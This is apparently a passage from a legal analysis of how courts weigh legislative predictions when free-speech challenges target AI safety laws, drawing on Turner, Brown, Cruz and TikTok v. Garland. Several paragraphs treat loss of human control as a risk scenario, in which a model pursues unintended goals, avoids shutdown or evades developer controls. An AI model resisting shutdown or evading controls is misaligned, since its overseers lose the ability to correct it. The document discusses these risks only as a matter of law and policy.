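- An academic article found that indebted politicians were more likely to switch their votes after receiving money from the banking or insurance industries. However, its authors could not separate corrupt bargains from legitimate influence, and they had not established causation.
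- In an online poll that the government commissioned for the lawsuit, most respondents thought that people who donate after an election expect a political favor. The pollsters had not defined "political favor" or asked whether people who donate *before* an election expect one too.
- A few senators had warned of corruption during debate, but Roberts said that stray remarks were neither evidence nor legislative findings.

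The government also appealed to common sense, comparing the repayment of a candidate's loan to a gift. Roberts answered that repayment merely returns candidates to their financial position before the loan. When the government asked for deference under *Turner II*, he said that Congress's judgment did not rest on "vast amounts of data" and that deference was especially inappropriate because members of Congress might have passed the law to protect themselves from wealthy challengers. A developer could use most of this reasoning against a state with a thin record, but the point about self-interest would be harder to apply because regulating AI companies does not obviously help legislators keep their seats.

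Justice Elena Kagan, joined by two other justices, applied the sliding scale in her dissent. She thought the government needed fewer examples because politicians might obviously do favors for people who put money in their pockets. She also argued that corrupt bargains are nearly impossible to detect and prove, so a lack of proven cases did not show that they were rare. She cited law firms in Ohio that gave almost $200,000 to help a new attorney general recover his personal loans and later received state contracts worth nearly $10 million in legal fees. A state could make a similar argument about AI misuse, since criminals do not announce which models they used and developers hold most of the records. But Kagan was in the minority, even though the idea that money can corrupt politicians is hardly novel.

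### Proof of causation under strict scrutiny

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling or renting violent video games to minors. The Court applied strict scrutiny because the law was content-based. California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to children. It argued that it did not need to show one under *Turner I*, because the legislature could make a predictive judgment from competing psychological studies.

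Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, replied that *Turner I* had applied intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral law. Under strict scrutiny, California bore the risk of uncertainty, and "ambiguous proof will not suffice." Nearly all the research showed correlation rather than causation, and the effects were tiny. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore." California's main expert, the psychologist Craig Anderson, admitted that the effects were about as large as those of violence on television, and that researchers had found the same effects in children who watched Bugs Bunny cartoons.

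Justice Samuel Alito agreed that the law was invalid, in his view because its wording was too vague, but he objected to the majority's confidence. He wrote that courts should be cautious about new technology and not hastily dismiss legislators, who may understand its implications better than judges. Scalia answered that the studies in the record were about the new technology and still did not prove enough. He also pointed out that Justice Breyer, who would have upheld the law, admitted that he could not say whether the studies on his side were right. Disagreement among experts helped defeat the state in *Brown*, although it had not defeated the government in *Turner II*.

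A state would therefore have great difficulty defending a content-based AI law with forecasts alone. It cannot prove that a model caused an attack that has not happened. A controlled experiment comparing people with and without a model's help could provide stronger evidence, but the court might still ask whether success in the experiment would lead to a real attack.

### Three predictions about AI

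*Shrink Missouri*'s scale would be more useful under intermediate scrutiny, where the parties would first argue about what counts as novel. A developer would say that frontier AI is so new that a state needs strong proof of every harm it predicts from the technology. The state would reply that the scale depends on whether the government's *justification* is new, and that people can use a new technology to do an old kind of harm. It would add that the Court in *Turner II* considered deference especially important when an industry is changing rapidly. The state's reading seems better, but it would help the state less with some predictions about AI than with others.

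Suppose a state predicts that AI models will help criminals break into hospital networks and lock patients' records for ransom. The harm is not novel, because criminals already do this, and it is plausible that a model that writes useful code for programmers can write it for criminals. On the sliding scale, the state should not need much more evidence than that. But the developer could argue, as the video game companies did successfully, that its product adds little to what is already available. If criminals can do the same damage with existing tools, restricting the model might not help. The developer could also cite *Cruz*, where the government lost partly because it needed evidence of corruption and had only evidence of influence. Evidence of ordinary cybercrime might likewise fail to support a law about catastrophes.

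Biological weapons are also an old fear. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to kill people with anthrax in 1993, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. The newer claim is that an AI model could give people without scientific training enough help to make such a weapon. A state would argue that this is plausible because a model that gave terrorists expert advice would be dangerous, just as a human expert would be. The developer would answer that Aum had money and trained scientists and still failed, which suggests that making and spreading a pathogen takes practical skills that nobody can learn from a chatbot. The state could reply that if the cult failed because of technical mistakes, a model that corrected them might have changed the outcome.

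Both accounts sound reasonable, so a court cannot choose between them by common sense. *Rubin* suggests that a court would want evidence on the disputed question of how much a model improves a would-be attacker's chances. The state would probably need more proof than it would for cyberattacks, but it would not have to prove that terrorists want biological weapons or that such weapons can kill.

The most novel of the three predictions is loss of human control, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and people are unable to stop it. No AI system has caused mass deaths this way. The state would try to make the prediction sound more familiar by breaking it into parts: programmers know that software often does things they did not intend, and a system given a task may have a reason to avoid being shut down before completing it. The developer would compare this argument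 to Dooner's affidavit, which also inferred future misconduct from a supposed motive.

That comparison would be fair if the state had only a theory, but much weaker if the state could show that models had already evaded their developers' controls, because Florida's accountancy board lost partly because it did not offer a single example of the harm it feared. Even then, judges who find it absurd that such a failure could lead to a catastrophe might demand evidence that could exist only after a catastrophe. A legislature worried about loss of control should therefore put the technical reasons for its fear into the record, so that the case depends less on a judge's intuition.

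A state can defend a law without relying entirely on its most novel prediction. In *Edenfield* and *Rubin*, the Court considered each interest the government asserted separately. If a law requires developers to publish how they manage several dangers, good evidence about cyberattacks might justify that duty even if the judge considers loss of control conjectural. But if the law also required companies to report signs that a model was resisting shutdown, the state would need evidence about loss of control in particular.

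## Do judges or legislators have the last word on the facts?

A legislature might find that AI models can help people build weapons, and a judge who has heard the evidence might disagree. Whose view prevails depends partly on the distinction between adjudicative and legislative facts, which the law professor Kenneth Culp Davis drew in a 1942 article. Adjudicative facts concern the parties to a case. Davis later described them as "who did what, where, when, how, and with what motive or intent." Legislative facts are general facts about the world on which a rule of law depends. Despite the name, courts rely on them too, often in cases that involve no statute.

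Legislative facts include whether frontier models can materially help people build weapons, while adjudicative facts include whether one company's model did help somebody build one. When a developer sues before a law takes effect, most of the important disputes will be about legislative facts. If California later fined the developer for failing to publish a safety framework, the court would also need adjudicative facts, such as how much computation it had used to train its model.

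The line between legislative and adjudicative facts is hard to draw for frontier AI because so few companies build it. Most evidence about what frontier models can do comes from tests of particular companies' models, and one of those companies may be the plaintiff. In a law review article on legislative facts, Proctor (2024) considers the category vague and suggests sorting such facts by the role they play in deciding a case. Under that approach, test results for the plaintiff's model would presumably be legislative facts when the court is deciding whether the state may regulate frontier models, and adjudicative facts when it is deciding whether the plaintiff broke the law.

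### What depends on the label

*Rule 201* of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows judges to accept some adjudicative facts without proof, which is called judicial notice. The fact must be beyond reasonable dispute, either because people in the area generally know it or because anyone can check it in a source whose accuracy can't reasonably be questioned. The parties have a right to be heard about it. A judge could not use this rule to declare that a company's model had helped a terrorist if the company denied it. The state would have to produce evidence, and the company could cross-examine the state's witnesses.

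The rule expressly excludes legislative facts, and no other federal evidence rule covers judicial notice of them. The advisory committee explained why in a note that relies heavily on Davis. He thought judge-made law would stop growing if judges could consider only indisputable facts, since the facts they most need in hard cases are usually disputed. The committee's example was *Hawkins v. United States* (1958), in which the Supreme Court refused to let one spouse testify against the other in a criminal case because it thought such testimony would destroy almost any marriage. The committee called this belief "scarcely" indisputable and asked whether the Court should therefore have ignored it.

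The committee wanted judges to have the same freedom with legislative facts that they have when they research the law. They may reject what both sides say, ignore the sources the parties cite, or look for data themselves. They do not have to make formal findings or give the parties any notice beyond the usual exchange of briefs. They may also take evidence in the ordinary way. In 1934, for example, the Supreme Court sent a case about New York's milk controls back to a lower court to hear evidence on the industry's economics.

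A judge who wants to know whether frontier models are dangerous could therefore hold a trial with expert witnesses or read the research in chambers. The judge could even cite a system card published after the lawyers finished arguing. A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, risks and safeguards.

Calling a fact "legislative" may also affect appeals. An appeals court must normally accept a trial judge's factual findings unless they are clearly erroneous. In *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), Ardia McCree, whom an Arkansas jury had convicted of murder, argued that juries are more likely to convict when the court has removed everyone who would never vote for a death sentence. A federal trial judge agreed after receiving about 15 social science studies. McCree said the Supreme Court could reject this finding only for clear error. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the Court,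 was "far from persuaded" that the clear-error standard applied to legislative facts. He noted that another appeals court had read the same studies and reached the opposite conclusion. He did not settle the question, because the Court ruled against McCree even on the assumption that the studies were right.

The same thing could easily happen with AI. A judge in California and a judge in New York might hear the same experts and disagree about whether models help people make biological weapons. If appeals courts deferred to both, the First Amendment would permit a law in one state and forbid an identical law in the other. Most federal appeals courts say they review legislative facts afresh, but their practice has been inconsistent, and so has the Supreme Court's. In *Glossip v. Gross* (2015), the Court upheld a method of execution partly because the trial judge had not clearly erred in finding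 that the sedative midazolam would very probably prevent a prisoner from feeling pain. It deferred to that finding even though a drug's effect on people looks like a legislative fact.

Blocher and Garrett (2023), in *Fact Stripping*, argue that the Supreme Court has increasingly reversed lower courts because it disagreed with them about facts. The Constitution lets Congress regulate the Court's appellate jurisdiction over both law and fact, and they suggest that Congress could use this power to make appellate judges defer to trial courts' factual findings. Unless Congress does so, a state that persuades a trial judge that AI is dangerous may have to persuade the appeals court again.

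In free speech cases, appeals courts sometimes review even adjudicative facts independently. *Constitutional Fact Review* (Monaghan, 1985) discusses *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union* (1984), a dispute over a magazine's review of a loudspeaker. The Supreme Court held that appellate judges must decide for themselves whether the record clearly proves "actual malice," meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

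### Cases that limit deference to legislatures

The developer's more ambitious argument is that no judge should defer to the legislature at all when a law burdens speech. The best quotation for this argument comes from *Landmark Communications, Inc. v. Virginia* (1978). In 1975 a Virginia newspaper accurately reported that a state commission was investigating a judge, whom it named. Virginia law made it a crime to reveal this, and a court convicted the newspaper's publisher and fined it $500. The state's highest court upheld the conviction. It acknowledged that the record contained no "actual facts" proving a danger to the administration of justice, but thought the legislature's finding of danger was enough.

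The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It said that when a law threatens free speech, deference to the legislature's findings "cannot limit judicial inquiry." Otherwise legislatures would decide how much free speech the Constitution protects. Virginia had offered "little more than assertion and conjecture" to show that its commission needed criminal penalties against outsiders, and more than 40 states with similar commissions managed without them.

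The Court repeated the point in *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), after Congress had banned indecent commercial telephone messages to keep children from hearing them. The FCC already had milder rules that let companies use credit cards, access codes or scrambling to exclude children. The government asked the Court to accept Congress's conclusion that only a total ban would work. But apart from conclusory statements by the bill's supporters, the congressional record contained no evidence about how well the milder rules worked. The Court struck down the ban.

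These cases seem to contradict the *Turner* decisions, but Justice Kennedy tried to reconcile them in *Turner I*. He cited *Sable* for the judges' duty to use independent judgment, then limited that duty by barring them from weighing the evidence afresh.

The kind of law also matters. In *Landmark*, Virginia had punished a newspaper for reporting truthfully on a public official, and the ban in *Sable* was content-based. A developer challenging a law about safety frameworks would quote *Landmark*, but the state could fairly answer that it was not punishing anyone for reporting the news. That answer would be weaker if the law penalized a company for what its model told users.

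*Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007) shows that a legislature can get important facts wrong and still have its law upheld. Congress had banned one method of late abortion without an exception for the woman's health. It found that no medical school taught the method and that doctors agreed it was never medically necessary. Testimony in three trial courts showed both findings were wrong. The Justice Department nevertheless asked the Supreme Court to uphold the law on the findings alone.

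Kennedy, again writing for the majority, refused, saying that the Court reviews congressional findings deferentially but keeps "an independent constitutional duty" to review them where constitutional rights are at stake. He still upheld the law. The false claim of a consensus mattered little because doctors disagreed about whether the ban would endanger women, and legislatures have wide discretion when the medical or scientific facts are uncertain. A state that declared that all scientists expect an AI catastrophe would make the same mistake as Congress, but it could still argue that serious disagreement among scientists was enough to justify its law.

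That argument is limited because *Carhart* was not a speech case, and in 2022 the Court overruled the abortion-rights precedents it had applied there. In the violent video game case, the Court counted scientific uncertainty against California because strict scrutiny applied. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state would have a better chance of relying on *Carhart* and *Turner II* together, though neither case involved a harm as unfamiliar as an AI catastrophe.

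*Judging Facts Like Law* (McGinnis and Mulaney 2008) argues that courts should not defer to Congress's fact-finding when they decide whether a law is constitutional. The article observes that Kennedy described the Court's review as deferential but then quoted a 1932 precedent that calls for courts to determine independently all the facts needed to enforce constitutional rights.

### Are judges any better at finding facts?

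If courts stop deferring to legislatures, they have to rely more on their own fact-finding, which also has critics. *The Role of Non-Adjudicative Facts in Judicial Decisionmaking* (Dyk, 2023) summarizes a study by the law professor Allison Orr Larsen of 120 of the most prominent Supreme Court decisions from 2000 to 2010. Ninety of the decisions cited a source for at least one legislative fact, and 77 percent of those 90 cited at least one such source that was not in the parties' briefs. The losing side had no chance to show that those sources were wrong.

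Larsen also criticizes the Court's use of amicus briefs, which outsiders file to support one side or offer information. She thinks they overwhelm the justices with late, untested factual claims from advocates, and that the justices then cite the briefs as authority instead of the underlying research. Her criticism would be relevant to a major AI case, because trade groups, AI safety organizations and academics would probably all file briefs.

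In 2017 the news organization ProPublica found seven factual errors in a modest sample of Supreme Court opinions from 2011 to 2015. It also described a 2002 opinion in which four justices cited an estimate that as many as 80 percent of untreated sex offenders commit new sex crimes. The estimate came from a magazine article whose author later admitted it was a guess, and studies put the true rate at a small fraction of that.

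Dyk, a federal appeals judge, replies that courts have always needed general facts and should use them more carefully, not abandon them. In 1908 the future justice Louis Brandeis defended an Oregon limit on women's working hours with a 113-page brief that included extracts from more than ninety reports by American and European officials, and the Court upheld the limit. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which declared racial segregation in public schools unconstitutional, the justices relied on psychological studies that lawyers on both sides had already argued about. Dyk wants courts to let the parties challenge empirical sources, to ask whether experts accept a study, and to distrust claims from people with an interest in the outcome.

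Dyk is more worried about predictions, because nobody can test them in advance. In *Clinton v. Jones* (1997), the Court allowed a civil suit against a sitting president and predicted that it was unlikely to take much of his time. That prediction proved quite wrong. When direct evidence is unavailable, he recommends looking for past problems in the same area or a related one. A developer would welcome that advice, since there has been no AI catastrophe. But a state could cite ordinary cyberattacks or earlier attempts at biological terrorism as problems in a related area.

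Dyk is discussing predictions by judges, not legislators, but his warning partly supports the state. A judge who strikes down an AI law because catastrophe seems too unlikely is also making a forecast, usually with less time and technical help than a legislature has. The developer has a good answer. Because the state has the burden of proof, the judge can rule against it for insufficient evidence without deciding that catastrophe is unlikely.

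Deferring to the government on the facts can also be risky. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Court upheld a wartime order that excluded Japanese Americans from the West Coast. It accepted, without requiring supporting evidence, the government's claim that they threatened national security. The FBI had already investigated the alleged disloyalty and found no evidence of it.

### Do state legislatures get the same deference?

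The Supreme Court has not squarely decided whether the deference in *Turner* extends to states. It gave two reasons for deferring to Congress. The first, Congress's ability to gather information, applies weakly to a state legislature that meets for a few months a year, has a small staff and holds one short hearing on a bill. The second, respect for legislative power, applies more strongly because setting policy is also a state legislature's job.

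Other cases suggest that states get some deference. In *Carhart* the Court said that "state and federal legislatures" have wide discretion when the science is uncertain. When California cited *Turner I* in the video game case, the Court answered that a different level of scrutiny applied. It did not rely on California being a state rather than Congress. The language in *Landmark* did concern a state's finding, but the Court quoted it against Congress in *Sable*, so that language does not suggest that states deserve less deference than Congress.

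*Munro v. Socialist Workers Party* (1986) is even more helpful to states. Washington State kept minor-party candidates off the general election ballot unless they won at least 1 percent of the primary vote. The Supreme Court did not make the state prove that crowded ballots had confused voters, because that would mean waiting for the political system to suffer some damage. It said legislatures may respond to potential problems "with foresight rather than reactively." But it added that the response must be reasonable and must not significantly burden constitutional rights, and a developer would dispute that an AI law meets those conditions. Voter confusion is also a much more familiar danger than an AI catastrophe.

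A court will probably give a state some deference but examine a prediction more closely if the legislature did little to investigate it. The number of hearings should matter less than whether lawmakers had real evidence on the disputed points. One hearing where experts explained and defended their test results would support a prediction better than ten where witnesses only said they were worried.

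### Can a state use evidence that appeared after the vote?

The Supreme Court has used later evidence without giving a general rule for its use. In *Turner II*, it confirmed Congress's prediction partly with material that Congress had not seen. In *Carhart*, it used trial testimony to reject findings in the statute and said that some important ones "have been superseded," whether or not they were accurate when made. If a developer may use new evidence to attack a finding, it would be odd to bar the state from using it to support one.

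A court may be asking whether the legislature acted reasonably when it voted, or whether the danger is real now. Research published two years after the vote is of little help with the first question, but the newest research is usually the best evidence on the second. In *Landmark*, the Court quoted Justice Brandeis's view that a defendant must be free to argue about whether a clear danger "actually did exist at the time." Brandeis was writing in 1927 about prosecutions for dangerous speech, and he seems to have meant the time when the defendant acted, not when the legislature passed the law.

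New evidence cannot support every defense of a law. In *United States v. Virginia* (1996), a sex discrimination case, the Court said that a state's justification must be genuine and not "invented *post hoc* in response to litigation." This requirement concerns the state's purpose, so it would not prevent California from offering a new study of the danger its legislature had identified. But it could be a problem if California passed a law because of cyberattacks and later defended it with research on biological weapons.

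The safer course is for the legislature to hold new hearings and pass the law again with updated findings. That would put the new evidence in the legislative record, so the state would not need to rely on an exception the Court has never clearly defined.

### What if a finding goes out of date?

Courts have accepted for at least a century that a valid law can lose its factual basis. In *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), a landlord argued that the emergency behind rent control in Washington, D.C., had ended. Justice Holmes agreed that a law based on an emergency may stop operating when the emergency ends. The Court sent the case back for evidence about conditions in the city on the relevant dates. In *United States v. Carolene Products Co.* (1938), the Court said more generally that a challenger may try to show that the facts supporting a law no longer exist.

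A court may discount old research even if nobody has disproved it. Three of the studies in *Lockhart* had already failed to persuade the Court in 1968, and Rehnquist remarked that they had changed only by getting 18 years older. The same objection could arise sooner for AI studies, because they become outdated much faster.

If newer models turn out to be more dangerous than the ones the legislature considered, its findings are out of date but the case for the law is stronger. The only question for the state is whether it may use the new evidence. The developer has a real argument if the danger has fallen, for example because companies have adopted safeguards that reliably stop models from helping with weapons. The state could answer that companies might remove the safeguards without the law, but it would need some evidence, like the internal memos from cable companies that the government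 produced in *Turner*.

A law's details can also become outdated while the danger remains. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the Voting Rights Act's formula for deciding which states and counties needed federal approval to change their voting rules. Congress had compiled a huge record when it renewed the Act in 2006, but it kept a formula based on data from the 1960s and 1970s. The majority held that Congress had not used its new evidence to write a formula that fit current conditions. The decision was about federal power over states, not speech, but a developer could make a similar argument about a computing threshold. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, a law that covers only models above the old threshold will miss them.

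No Supreme Court decision establishes how often a legislature must update its findings about a fast-changing technology. Many state legislatures could not meet a duty to update them every few months. Texas's, for instance, normally meets only once every two years. A legislature can reduce the problem by basing its findings on several generations of models instead of one test, and by telling an agency to review the threshold regularly. A developer could still argue that the danger has passed, but would find it harder to portray the law as a response to models that nobody uses anymore.

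## What did TikTok v. Garland decide about threats that had not materialized?

In April 2024 Congress passed a law to separate TikTok from its parent company, ByteDance, which has operations in China and must obey Chinese law. About 170 million Americans used the short-video platform. Congress worried that the Chinese government would use TikTok to collect their personal data and secretly alter what they watched, but nobody had proved that China had done either to American users.

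From January 19, 2025, the law prohibited other companies from distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok in the United States unless a sale ended Chinese control. TikTok said it could not arrange a sale in the 270 days allowed. The government did not dispute this, so in practice the law was a ban. The D.C. Circuit upheld the law in December 2024 in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024). The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before the prohibition took effect. All nine justices agreed with the result, and eight joined the unsigned opinion's analysis of the evidence.

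### How the Court reached intermediate scrutiny

The U.S. Supreme Court first considered whether the law regulated speech. The law set rules about who could own TikTok, and the challengers named no case in which the Court had treated a rule about corporate control as a direct regulation of expression. But closing a platform with 170 million users would clearly burden what they could say and watch, so the Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have held that it did, because TikTok engages in expression when it chooses and arranges videos.

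The Court then held that the law was content-neutral. Congress had targeted TikTok because of China's control over it, and TikTok could not escape the law by showing different videos. The goal of keeping Americans' data from China also had nothing to do with any video's message. The challengers objected that Congress had singled out one speaker. The Court replied, as it had in *Turner I*, that lawmakers may do this if the speaker has a special characteristic that justifies it. TikTok met that test because it held a huge amount of sensitive data and a foreign adversary could control its parent company.

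A state would have to get past both steps before it could use the rest of the opinion to defend an AI law. It could argue that training a model above a computing threshold is a special characteristic. But a rule about what a company must publish, or what its model may tell users, is much harder to call content-neutral than a rule about who may own an app.

### Why an unrealized threat was enough

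TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it collected or what a spy agency could do with it. It argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because China had better ways to get information about Americans. An AI developer would similarly argue that terrorists have easier ways to get help with weapons than asking a chatbot.

In *TikTok v. Garland*, eight justices of the U.S. Supreme Court relied on the *Turner I* plurality's language on deference to predictions. The Court added that even if China had not yet used ByteDance to get Americans' data, the challengers had given no reason to doubt that the government's prediction was at least a reasonable inference from substantial evidence.

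This wording favors the government. The government predicted only that China might demand the data, and the Court did not ask how likely that was. The Court also faulted the challengers for not showing that the inference was unreasonable, although the government normally has to justify a law that burdens speech. The Court probably did not mean to shift the burden of proof, since it had already described the government's evidence, but a state's lawyers would quote the sentence.

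The government had evidence of several kinds:

- TikTok collected a great deal of information. A House committee report, citing public reporting, listed users' precise locations, phone contacts and private messages. A draft of TikTok's proposed security agreement with the government mentioned keystroke patterns. If a user shared a contact list, TikTok could also learn about people who had never used the app.
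- Chinese law requires ByteDance to assist the government's intelligence work and to ensure that the government can reach its private data.
- China had spent years gathering data on Americans. The D.C. Circuit gave examples of Chinese hacking, including the theft of federal personnel records and of financial data on 147 million Americans from a credit-reporting agency.
- Officials had negotiated with ByteDance through 2021 and 2022 and decided that its proposed safeguards were inadequate. According to the government, the company had refused to stop collecting American users' data or sending it to China to train TikTok's recommendation algorithm.

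This evidence supported each step of the prediction, though it didn't show that China's government had taken Americans' data from TikTok. TikTok had the data, China could order ByteDance to hand it over, and China had already gone to great trouble to get similar data elsewhere. Florida's accountancy board had offered much less evidence in *Edenfield*.

*TikTok* therefore supports a state's prediction of a first event better than *Turner* does. The Court counted China's earlier hacking as evidence of what China might do with TikTok, even though that hacking did not involve TikTok. That reasoning would help a state that cited earlier attempts at biological terrorism. The developer would answer that the government in *TikTok* was predicting the behavior of one known actor with a long record, while a state would be predicting what unknown criminals might do.

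The developer could also argue that the harm in *TikTok* had partly begun. The D.C. Circuit cited former employees who said that TikTok staff shared American users' data on internal systems that ByteDance employees in China could access, and that a ByteDance subsidiary had approved sending American data to China several times. This did not prove that the Chinese government had received any data, but the data had already moved partway along the route that Congress feared. The Supreme Court did not mention these disclosures when it discussed TikTok's argument about probability, so its reasoning does not seem to depend on them.

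### What *Humanitarian Law Project* added

Besides *Turner*, the Court cited *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a case about a federal law against giving "material support" to foreign terrorist organizations. The law covered training and expert advice as well as money and weapons. An American human rights group wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the State Department had designated as a terrorist organization, to use international law to resolve disputes peacefully. The group argued that the government could not punish people for teaching nonviolence.

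The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the government. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that a terrorist group could use legal skills as part of a broader strategy, and that outside help could free up its resources for violence and make the group look legitimate. He applied a more demanding standard than intermediate scrutiny, but wrote that the government does not have to "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle" before courts give weight to its conclusions about national security. *Judicial Underreach* (Sharp 2026), a law student's article, describes the decision as an example of what some scholars call "watered-down strict scrutiny," in which a court announces a strict test and then defers to the government.

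In *TikTok*, the U.S. Supreme Court took its test from *Turner* and relied on *Humanitarian Law Project* for extra deference to the government. It first called the government's inference reasonable. It then said it gave the government's "informed judgment" substantial respect because, in national security cases, information can be difficult to obtain and the effects of conduct difficult to assess.

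A state would argue that the same test should apply to a domestic law, because the Court found that the evidence satisfied *Turner* before it mentioned national security. That is a natural reading of the order of the Court's points. But both points appear in a single paragraph, and a lower court could fairly treat them as one reason. The Court did not say whether the government would have won without the national security point.

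### The appeals court's stricter test

The D.C. Circuit had upheld the law under a harder test, strict scrutiny. Two of the three judges assumed that this test applied because the government's fear of covert manipulation at least arguably concerned the content of videos. In the violent video game case, the Supreme Court had said that ambiguous proof could not satisfy strict scrutiny. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless accepted two forecasts, saying that the government "need not wait for a risk to materialize" before acting on national security.

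The evidence of manipulation was weaker than the evidence about data. The government acknowledged having no specific intelligence that China had forced TikTok to manipulate content in the United States. It relied on evidence that ByteDance and TikTok had censored content in other countries at China's demand, and predicted that they would try to comply if China asked again. The court accepted this prediction, noting that TikTok had never squarely denied manipulating content at China's direction and that the lack of American examples might only reflect how hard the platform was to monitor.

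TikTok also wanted further proceedings on whether its proposed security agreement would have protected Americans. The agreement would have limited ByteDance's access to data and had the American company Oracle inspect TikTok's source code. The court refused because the two sides mostly agreed about what the agreement provided and disagreed about whether it was enough, which the court called a dispute "of judgment not of fact."

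The distinction between disputes of fact and disputes of judgment could matter a lot in an AI case. A developer and a state might agree about how a safety filter works and how often it fails in tests, but disagree about whether that failure rate is acceptable. If a court considered this a question of judgment, the state might win without a trial. That would favor the government even though whether a safeguard will work is partly a factual question, on which experts could testify.

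The D.C. Circuit also rejected TikTok's argument that Congress had to put findings in the statute. But it stressed that its conclusion was "fact-bound" and that both Congress and the executive branch had investigated TikTok for years. Senior intelligence and law enforcement officials had supplied sworn statements for the lawsuit. A state legislature that passed an AI law without findings would probably have no comparable record to rely on.

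Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan agreed with the result but would have applied intermediate scrutiny to both justifications. He wrote that under *Turner II*, TikTok could not win just by pointing to conflicting evidence.

### What the Court left undecided about manipulation

The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether the fear of covert manipulation was content-based, or what test applies when Congress has both a content-neutral reason and a content-based one. It said it did not need to, because Congress would have passed the law for data protection alone. The House report had focused overwhelmingly on data, and no legislator seemed to have disputed the risk to it. The law had also passed by 352 votes to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate.

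So the government won on its stronger prediction, and the Supreme Court did not endorse the D.C. Circuit's view of the weaker one. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, approved of this, writing that "one man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'"

State legislatures often have mixed reasons too. A legislature might require developers to protect their models from theft while also worrying about what the models tell users. A developer would argue that the second concern makes the whole law content-based. The state could answer this better if the legislative record showed that theft alone was reason enough for the law. *TikTok* would not help the state defend a provision that only makes sense as a limit on what models say.

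### The critics' objections

In *The Exception That Persists*, a law review article about the TikTok law, Wang and Lee argue that the Court accepted predictions about national security without demanding substantial evidence. That goes too far, because the Court explicitly applied the substantial-evidence test and cited a public record, without using the classified evidence the government had also filed. Wang and Lee are more persuasive when they make the narrower point that the Court's evidence of China's long effort to collect data concerned China in general, not TikTok.

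Wang and Lee also contrast the decision with *Marland v. Trump* (2020), in which a federal district judge blocked President Trump's earlier attempt to restrict TikTok. The judge observed that the government had phrased its own descriptions of the threat "in the hypothetical." *Marland* mainly concerned the president's powers under an emergency statute, so it does not directly conflict with *TikTok v. Garland*. But the two cases show that judges can disagree about whether much the same fear is speculative. Congress's vote and four more years of investigation and negotiation may explain the different outcomes.

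If courts defer more when a danger is hidden, the government may also find it easier to win when it knows less. Wang and Lee accept that proving secret data transfers can be impractical, but warn that courts should not defer blindly because the technology is complex. AI laws would raise the same problem, since nobody fully understands why large models behave as they do, and a state could use that ignorance to support almost any prediction about them.

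Sharp criticizes the Court for not examining how substantial, likely or imminent the harm was. This is a fair description, because when TikTok argued about likelihood, the Court answered that the inference was reasonable without saying how probable a demand from China was. Sharp wants courts to distinguish demonstrated threats from speculative ones. She also complains that the Court largely ignored covert influence, which she considers the deeper danger. But the direct evidence that covert influence had happened in the United States was the weakest part of the government's case.

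In a March 2024 commentary that Wang and Lee cite, published before the law passed, Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute argued that the government had not offered enough evidence to justify restricting speech on national security grounds. The government later gave the courts much more evidence, so her criticism does not settle whether the final record was adequate. It is still a reasonable objection to how little evidence the public could see while Congress debated the bill. A state could avoid the same objection by publishing its evidence on AI before the vote.

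### Does the decision extend to domestic AI laws?

The best argument for extending *TikTok* to AI is that its main rule came from *Turner*, a case about cable television rather than national security. The U.S. Supreme Court applied *Turner*'s language on forecasting to a threat that had not been carried out. It would be strange to let Congress rely on predictions about what China might do with an app but never let a legislature rely on predictions about what criminals might do with an AI model. The Court's remarks about evolving threats and scarce information also describe frontier AI fairly well.

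But the Court discouraged broad readings. It decided the case a month after taking it, and said its analysis was "narrowly focused" because of the short schedule and the new technology. It emphasized the "inherent narrowness" of its holding that Congress could single out TikTok, and said a law aimed at any other speaker would require a separate inquiry. Gorsuch called his observations tentative. Even Wang and Lee, who fear that the reasoning will spread, say nobody should read the decision as a "general license." They attribute it to an unusual combination of a designated foreign adversary, broad agreement in Congress and a platform subject to a rival country's laws.

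The national security setting of TikTok v. Garland is the biggest obstacle for a state that wants to rely on the case. Judges defer to the federal government on foreign threats partly because it has intelligence agencies and constitutional responsibility for foreign affairs, which California lacks. Congress could have a stronger claim to deference for its own AI law, especially if federal agencies had studied the danger first.

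How well these precedents fit also depends on the type of danger. A law requiring developers to protect their models from foreign spies would be closest to *TikTok*, because China has a record of stealing data and a security rule does not depend on what a model says. The danger from weapons is further from *TikTok* but still resembles *Humanitarian Law Project*, because both involve expert help reaching people who want to kill. Loss of control fits worst, because no foreign enemy has to be involved and intelligence agencies may know less about the problem than developers do.

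Even the comparison with weapons is limited, because the law in *Humanitarian Law Project* applied to people who worked with or for a designated foreign terrorist organization. Roberts wrote that the Court was not suggesting Congress could restrict independent speech in the same way or ban similar support for domestic organizations. A company that offers a model to the general public is not working with terrorists just because a terrorist might use it.

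*TikTok* would be even less help to a government that wanted to keep dangerous AI research secret. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis of proposals to restrict AI development, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to treat required secrecy as a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication. The government would have to show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. Mark and Scher argue that governments must act before misaligned AI causes a catastrophe, because people may be unable to recover from one. If they are right, the harm would be irreparable, but the government would still have to prove that it was immediate, and a prediction that something *might* happen would not be enough.

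After *TikTok*, a state would still have to prove that its law would work. The Court could easily see how a sale would help, since it would end ByteDance's control over TikTok, which China could use to obtain data. A state defending a safety-framework law could not point to such a direct connection. Even with that connection, Gorsuch doubted that the TikTok law would achieve its ends, because China might find another app.

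## Can the government rely on evidence the challenger cannot see?

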